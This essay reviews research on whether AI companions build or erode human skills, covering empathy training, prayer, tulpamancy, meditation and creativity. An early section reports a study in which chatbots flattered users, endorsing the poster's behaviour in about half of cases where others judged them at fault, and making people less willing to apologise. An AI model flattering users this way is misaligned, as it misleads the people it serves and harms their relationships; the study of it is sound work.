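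Confidence can be useful even when it exceeds skill. In Cameron and colleagues' experiments, people chose to empathise more often after being falsely told they were good at it. A shy man who wrongly thinks his companion has made him charming may finally go to a party and get real practice. But if he talks about himself all evening and nobody invites him back, he may not know why.

### Advice that takes your side

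Making up after a quarrel is also a social skill. It involves seeing the other person's point and working out what to apologise for, and people increasingly ask chatbots for help with it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested what happens when the chatbot takes the user's side.

The researchers first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

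The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table compares the sycophantic and critical versions on seven-point scales.

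| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making companions sound less human would therefore probably not solve the problem.

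These differences don't show that flattery made people more stubborn than they would have been without advice. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so part of the gap may come from criticism making them humbler. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, and found that one sycophantic conversation made people no more inclined to blame the other person than a neutral one did.

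Apologising is also not always good. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had already judged the participant to be at fault, but in the real ones, nobody knew who was at fault. A woman bullied by a colleague might be right to resist a chatbot that told her to make amends. The live chats are more realistic, but the imagined conflicts are better evidence that sycophancy can lead people to a wrong conclusion.

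People didn't seem to notice the problem, which is the most worrying finding for someone hoping to learn. They rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it had only echoed them. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is what people in a quarrel most need help to see.

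### Do unused skills fade?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about a slower harm, which Vallor calls moral deskilling. *Rituals and Machines* (2019), a Confucian response to Vallor, lays out the reasoning, which starts from the idea that people learn to be caring or patient much as they learn a practical skill, through repeated practice and suitable feedback. The training studies offer some support, since empathic replies improved with practice and feedback. But a caring person also has to mean what they say and recognise when sympathy is unwelcome, and those studies tested little of this.

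Vallor next assumes that people get this practice from particular human activities, such as friendship and looking after the sick. Noora is a partial exception, because its users practised with a machine. In passages from *The AI Mirror* that appear in the University of Helsinki's *Writing exercise about AI companionship*, Vallor accepts that some people use chatbots this way, to work through social anxiety and prepare for human contact. But Vallor calls it "a calamity" to use chatbots as a replacement for human love, or as something better.

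The argument also requires machines to take over enough of these activities to leave people short of practice. In one of Vallor's examples, if robots look after the old, fewer people will learn how to lift someone gently or talk to them while doing it. For companions, the closest evidence is the trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks and saw others slightly more often, but most of them had mainly used AI for work. Even a real fall in contact might not affect skill much, because someone who sees friends twice a week instead of three times still gets plenty of practice.

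The claim that less practice leads to less skill is the least tested step in the argument, and Smith and colleagues noted that nobody had yet documented such a decline. Never acquiring a skill seems a greater danger than losing one. A woman of 50 who has been comforting friends for 30 years probably won't forget how if she spends her evenings with Replika, but a boy of 13 who takes every awkward conversation to a chatbot might not learn how to handle them.

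The last premise, that losing these skills would be bad even if machines did the caring well, is a value judgement that no trial can settle. In *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor argues that looking after others can be morally valuable for the carer, and that debates about care robots have neglected this. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that more caring is always better for the carer. Vallor accepts robots that take over specific exhausting tasks so that people can do the rest. By the same reasoning, an AI companion that listens to a repeated worry late at night might leave a friend with more patience when the two people meet.

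Other philosophers think Vallor's account puts too much weight on the individual. *Rituals and Machines* objects to blaming deskilling on people's own bad choices, since customs and institutions shape what they do. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting people's character. If the same is true of care, a nursing home that replaced half its staff with robots could become worse at caring even if the remaining staff were as kind as before.

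### Testing ordinary companions

Lynn Koegel, who led the Noora trial, told Dolan that most apps of this kind have no scientific validation and that gains outside the programs are "infrequently measured". The main trials of general companionship, by Guingrich and Graziano, Fang and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues, asked people about their moods and social lives but didn't score how well they talked with another person. The Flourish app had students practise with real people, but its trial mainly measured well-being.

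*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied how personalising a chatbot affected users' closeness to it, their reliance on it and what they told it. For 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, 992 people talked with the chatbot about relationship topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. The study was a good opportunity to measure social skill, but its research questions did not include whether participants got better at things like setting boundaries.

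Noora's video call would be easy to adapt for companions. Researchers could randomly assign people to use an ordinary companion, a companion that gives honest feedback, or neither for several months. A stranger who didn't know their group would then talk to each person, mention having had a bad week, and disagree with them about something. Friends could rate them too, since a stranger can't tell whether someone remembers to ask how a friend's interview went.

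Researchers should score each social skill separately, because AI companions might improve some and weaken others. For example, a shy man who has confided in one for six months might open up more easily to a stranger but take it badly when the stranger disagrees with him.

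## Meditation, prayer and imagination

Unlike small talk, meditation, private prayer and daydreaming need no partner, so an AI companion that replaces them need not deprive anyone else of company. Congregations and meditation groups are partial exceptions, since many people learn these practices together. Any loss would fall mainly on the person who stopped practising.

The effort of meditating may itself produce the benefit, as it does in learning the piano, whereas the effort of seeing a friend may only be necessary to get their company. Suppose a woman meditates for 20 minutes after work, and a chatbot could calm her in five. If she only wants to be calm by dinner, she should use the chatbot. But if meditating also teaches her to notice that she is getting angry before she shouts at someone, five minutes of reassurance may not replace it.

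That argument contains two claims, that the practice changes the person and that the effort causes the change. The evidence is better for the first.

### How worshippers make God feel present

The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has studied for decades how invisible beings come to feel real. Her first subjects were educated Londoners who called themselves witches and magicians. In Tresch and Luhrmann's *Talking to spirits and other anthropotechnical things*, she recalls expecting them to defend their odd beliefs, but they talked instead about what they felt, such as power running through their veins. They said that anyone who wanted to understand magic would have to practise it.

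Luhrmann later heard similar things in the Vineyard, a network of more than 600 evangelical churches in the United States. Its members pray by imagining that they are walking or having coffee with God. In Big Questions Online's *What Happens When We Pray?*, Luhrmann writes that newcomers would say God didn't talk to them, but some months later some could recognise his voice the way they recognised their mother's on the phone. They had been learning to pick out the thoughts that come from God, which the church calls discernment. Such thoughts typically come unprompted, fit God's character and bring a sense of peace.

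Luhrmann calls this work "real-making". Nielsen (2026), in *Notes on Tanya M. Luhrmann's book 'How God Becomes Real'*, quotes the question behind it, which is why people would fast, chant for hours and build cathedrals if they simply took their gods' presence for granted. Luhrmann suggests that people may believe partly because they worship, since worship turns an abstract belief into a feeling that someone is there. This account is compatible with God's existence, since a believer can conclude that prayer teaches people to hear a God who was already speaking.

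### Prayer against lectures

In *Prayer as Inner Sense Cultivation*, Luhrmann and Morgain (2012) tested whether the practice itself makes a difference. They recruited 104 people, mostly from four charismatic churches near San Francisco, and gave each an iPod to use for half an hour a day, six days a week, for four weeks. They randomly assigned 56 to imaginative prayer and 48 to lectures on the Gospels. In the prayer recordings, listeners heard a Bible passage, then heard it again with invitations to imagine seeing the shepherd's face, talking with him and smelling the grass. Before the study, two thirds of participants had prayed for 15 minutes a day or less.

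An interviewer questioned everyone before and after the month. The table counts clear reports, out of about 50 people in each group. The figures for meaningful sensory experiences, such as hearing a voice when nobody present had spoken, come from the project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

| Reported for the month | Prayer | Lectures |
|---|---|---|
| God felt more like a person | 39 of 53 | 17 of 48 |
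| Overwhelming emotion linked to God | 10 | 2 |
| Sudden, deep understanding | 8 | 3 |
| Meaningful unusual sensory experience | 6 | 1 |
| Fleeting figures at the edge of vision | 8 | 9 |

The first result is the strongest, at 74% against 35%, a gap of 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 20 to 56). The lectures had also emphasised Jesus's humanity, so the comparison group had some reason to say yes too.

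But participants had been asked in the recordings to imagine Jesus beside them as a comforter, and the interviewer then asked them whether God had felt more like a person. Some may have said yes because they could tell what the study was about. The interviews covered dozens of experiences, so a few of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The main coder also knew who had done what, because participants talked about it, although Luhrmann checked the coding without knowing this.

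Participants would find it harder to produce the results they think researchers want on computer tests. The prayer group did better at spotting briefly flashed letters and at a task that required mental images. Grantome's summary qualifies both results with "possibly" and describes the differences in unusual sensory experience as not strong.

Nearly everyone said they had heard from God that month, and the groups did not differ in this. The prayer group heard from him more through images, feelings and bodily sensations, and the lecture group more through scripture, so each group seems to have heard from him more in the way it had practised.

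This is decent evidence that a month of practice changes people's experience, or at least what they say about it. It is much weaker evidence about effort, because both groups spent 12 hours. Imagining a scene is probably harder than listening to a lecture, but the trial compared two ways of paying attention and did not vary how hard people worked at either.

Effort can't be the whole explanation. At the start of the project, 13 of the 34 Vineyard participants said that God put thoughts in their minds every day, compared with none of the 13 Catholics. A church that expects God to speak this way probably makes people more likely to notice it. Temperament matters too, since people who easily become absorbed in music or daydreams tend to report more vivid experiences of God, though absorption did not explain the gap between the prayer and lecture groups. A survey of 1,779 American adults in Weisman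 and Luhrmann (2025), *Shifting Between Models of Mind*, supports the related idea that people hear God more readily if they can temporarily think of the boundary between mind and world as permeable.

### Making a companion by hand

Tulpamancers try to create a companion in their minds, called a tulpa, which they experience as having its own thoughts and wishes. The word reached Western readers through a 1929 travel book about Tibet by the explorer Alexandra David-Neel. The modern practice developed around 2011 and 2012 among online fans of the cartoon *My Little Pony* who wanted its characters to feel more real. Most practitioners today are young men, and few think their tulpas are supernatural.

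Tulpamancers call the work of creating a tulpa "forcing". A typical beginner chooses a personality for the tulpa, pictures it in detail and talks to it all day about whatever is going on. Hale, in *The Inner Vehicle*, describes "parroting", in which the beginner also makes up the tulpa's replies, as a child does with a puppet. Some practitioners warn against parroting because it becomes hard to tell who is talking. Tulpamancers say that eventually a reply comes that they didn't intend or predict.

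Tulpamancers themselves have noticed the resemblance to prayer. One wrote on Reddit that about 80% of one of Luhrmann's books would apply to them if "God" were replaced with "tulpas". Christian tulpamancers distinguish their tulpas from God, partly because a tulpa answers more directly.

A talk by Lifshitz and Kozhevnikov (2021) gives reason to doubt that creating a tulpa depends on hard work. Early practitioners often spent several hours a day for weeks trying to create one, a practice called forcing. The community has since moved towards an easier method, in which people assume the tulpa is already there, chat to it and wait. Practitioners of both methods report that the tulpa eventually answers. Lifshitz has tried the practice himself and found that getting a vague sense of someone's presence was "really not that difficult".

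There was no controlled comparison of the two methods, so the laborious one may still produce a more vivid companion. But even with the easy method, the person does all the imagining. The important thing may be that people make up the companion themselves, whether or not it feels like hard work.

### What tulpamancers report

According to Nautilus, a science magazine, people most often create tulpas to relieve loneliness, and some use them to rehearse social situations that make them anxious. People also give these reasons for using AI companions. Many tulpamancers told Lifshitz and Kozhevnikov that the practice had helped them feel supported or become more confident with people. One had been close to suicide when the tulpa argued against it, disagreeing so completely that this person became convinced the tulpa was someone other than themselves.

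Nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, as with the students who credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt. The study's 22 expert tulpamancers had all gone through psychiatric screening (Lifshitz, 2022). Experts are people for whom the practice worked, so they would not include someone who tried for two months and heard nothing, and probably not someone who became frightened and stopped.

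The surveys in *Tulpamancy* found that more than half of practitioners had a mental illness and that many reported improvement. People often take up such a practice when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved without it.

During the brain scans, tulpamancers finished sentences in their own inner voice, let the tulpa finish them, or imagined a friend or their mother doing so. They reported much less control when the tulpa spoke than when they imagined someone they knew. Lifshitz, in *Learning to sense God*, describes the brain findings as preliminary. If they hold up, they will help show that the tulpa's replies feel involuntary, but not that having a tulpa is good for anyone.

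A lonely person can also use a tulpa as a substitute for friends, even though developing one takes a great deal of effort. Someone who spends three hours a night on it has three fewer hours for other people, just as they would if they spent that time on Character.AI.

### Who supplies the words?

Children's imaginary friends usually appear without deliberate effort. In *My Neighbor*, Moriguchi and Shinohara (2012) introduced young children to an invisible person and an invisible stone. The children attributed thoughts and bodily functions to the person but not to the stone, and those who had imaginary friends did so more readily. Inventing a companion therefore comes easily to many children, which makes it a poor example of an effortful practice, although the child still has to supply both sides of the conversation.

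An AI companion differs from the others mainly in who supplies the replies.

| Companion | Source of the replies | What the person practises | What remains without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary friend | The child | Inventing another point of view | Everything, since there was no aid |
| Tulpa | The tulpamancer's mind, though it doesn't feel that way | Picturing, narrating, listening inwardly | The tulpa, for as long as it lasts |
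| God, in imaginative prayer | Thoughts the worshipper attributes to God | Picturing scenes, discernment | The practice, if the person keeps it up |
| AI companion | A language model | Describing feelings, role-play | Memories, and any skill that transfers |

Using AI companions can still take effort and imagination. A woman acting out a shipwreck with a Character.AI pirate has to picture the deck and decide what she does next, much as she would in a game with a friend. *Spiritual Chatbots in Uncertain Times* cites the anthropologist Fartein Nilsen's account of how Replika users train their companions to act more human, which Nilsen sees as a form of care. But the AI writes the companion's replies, so users don't have to invent them.

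*An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026) discusses the journalist Sam Kestenbaum's report on Americans who use ChatGPT to contact spirits. A spirit board could take all night to spell out a message, while ChatGPT produces four paragraphs almost at once. One man in Mississippi said he had been hearing from a spirit called Verya for years before ChatGPT existed. If he stopped using ChatGPT and could no longer hear Verya, the chatbot would have weakened something he used to do alone.

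### When an app leads the practice

The prayer group in Luhrmann and Morgain's trial also had help from a recording, which described the shepherd and the hill, then paused so that listeners could talk to him and imagine his answer. A chatbot playing the shepherd would answer during those pauses. That might hold people's attention better, but they would no longer have to imagine his reply.

In follow-up interviews a month after participants had returned their iPods, the prayer group was still more likely to say that the practice had changed their faith and their sense of God. These answers suggest a lasting effect, but they don't measure how well participants could do the practice without the iPods.

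Gál, Ștefan and Cristea (2021) pooled 34 randomised trials of mindfulness apps, with 7,566 participants, and found small to moderate reductions in stress, anxiety and depression. These outcomes don't show whether someone who has followed an app's spoken guidance for two months can sit quietly for 20 minutes with the phone switched off.

Most people who download a mental health app soon stop using it. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel et al., 2019) found that the median app kept only 3.3% of its users after 30 days. A chatbot that asked why someone had skipped a week might keep more people practising, and for someone who would otherwise give up within days, that could matter more than the risk of dependence.

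### Left alone with one's thoughts

People may turn to an AI companion partly because they dislike having nothing to do but think. In *Just think* (2014), Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues left people alone in a room for 6 to 15 minutes. Many found it hard to concentrate and did not much enjoy it. In one of the 11 studies, participants could give themselves an electric shock they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once.

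Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, objected to the conclusion, reported in newspapers, that people would rather suffer pain than think. The average enjoyment ratings were close to the middle of the scale, which they said suggests mild boredom more than misery. More than half of the 42 participants never pressed the button, and some who did may have done so out of curiosity, since the room contained nothing else to investigate.

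People also seem to expect thinking to be less enjoyable than it is. In *Thinking about thinking*, Hatano and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict how much they would enjoy sitting and waiting with nothing to do. The participants enjoyed it more than they had predicted.

An AI companion could therefore keep people from discovering that they can tolerate, or even like, their own company. A podcast could do the same, and phones already filled most idle minutes before people could use them to chat with Replika. Time alone with one's thoughts also isn't always good for people. Someone who spends it replaying the same humiliation from work may be better off talking to a chatbot, or to almost anyone else.

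### Creative work after the help has gone

Experiments on creativity come closer to testing whether AI weakens imagination, because they can measure what people produce alone after using it. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025), Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues gave 1,100 people creative tasks with a chatbot that supplied answers, a chatbot that coached them, or no chatbot. Everyone then worked alone. Chatbot help could improve people's results while they had it but could also leave them doing worse once it was removed.

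*When ChatGPT is Gone* (2024) followed 61 students for longer. Those who used ChatGPT over several days produced more creative work, but fell back to their earlier level when they lost access to it. Their ideas also remained more alike than those of students who hadn't used it. They ended up no less creative than they started, which is mildly reassuring, but the help hadn't taught them to be more creative on their own.

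These results fit the finding that people solved fewer fraction problems after losing AI help, but they come from short tasks that the researchers chose. A teenager who has spent two years writing an epic with a chatbot might have learned a good deal about plot, or might equally have come to rely on the chatbot whenever she got stuck.

### Crowding out or scaffolding?

The argument that companions crowd out these practices depends on the benefits of practice building up. Suppose a woman's first meditations give her about 3 points of calm and each session adds 0.05 points to the next, while a chat always gives her 6. The meditation gives her

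$$3 + 0.05n$$

points on evening *n*. The chat is better on every evening until the sixtieth, and she would have to meditate for 119 evenings before her total caught up. If she chooses whatever works best tonight, she will never get there. If meditation doesn't improve with practice, however, or the improvement stops after a month, she is right to choose the chat.

Beginners are the most likely to replace prayer with AI, because they get the least out of praying. A man who has prayed every morning for 40 years probably won't stop because ChatGPT can discuss the Psalms. A newcomer to a Vineyard church who has heard nothing from God for three months could open an app such as "Talk with Jesus" and get an answer at once. She might then never learn discernment, the skill of recognizing God's voice among her own thoughts, because the app's answers appear on a screen.

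Scaffolding might help the same newcomer. Many people who hear nothing for three months give up, and an app that told her what to picture, or suggested a passage to begin with, might keep her going. Some tulpamancers begin by parroting, or scripting the other side of the conversation, and stop when they no longer need to, which shows that starting with borrowed replies doesn't have to ruin a practice. A chatbot could supply the shepherd's words in the first week, only his questions in the second, and nothing by the fourth.

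Religious history also offers some support to defenders of AI companions. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council compares chatbots with saints, whom the historian Peter Brown called "invisible friends". Catholic women devoted to St Jude described him as a companion who had helped them for decades, with everything from finding a date for a school dance to choosing where to retire. He was always available and never tired of them, yet few people think of devotion to St Jude as the end of prayer. Unlike a chatbot, however, St Jude did not reply, so the women had to work out for themselves what he wanted them to do.

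Many people already bring religious questions to chatbots. In the Elon University survey, 26% of companion users had explored spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of more than 70 million requests about religion each week. Those requests could include homework on the Reformation as well as prayers, and neither figure measures whether anyone prays less.

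Both arguments therefore rest largely on analogy. The main companion trials did not track whether users who meditated or prayed kept doing so. Luhrmann and Morgain's trial did not involve AI, and the creativity experiments did not involve companions. The case of children is even more speculative, because Moriguchi and Shinohara's study predates toys that run on language models. It can't show whether children who have toys that talk back will still imagine replies from ordinary toys.

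Luhrmann and Morgain's design could be used for a direct test. Researchers could randomly assign people who are new to imaginative prayer to the original recordings, to a chatbot that plays the shepherd, or to a chatbot that says less each week. After two months, everyone would pray without a device, and interviewers who didn't know which group each person was in would ask what they had pictured and whether anything had surprised them. A year later, researchers could ask who still prayed.
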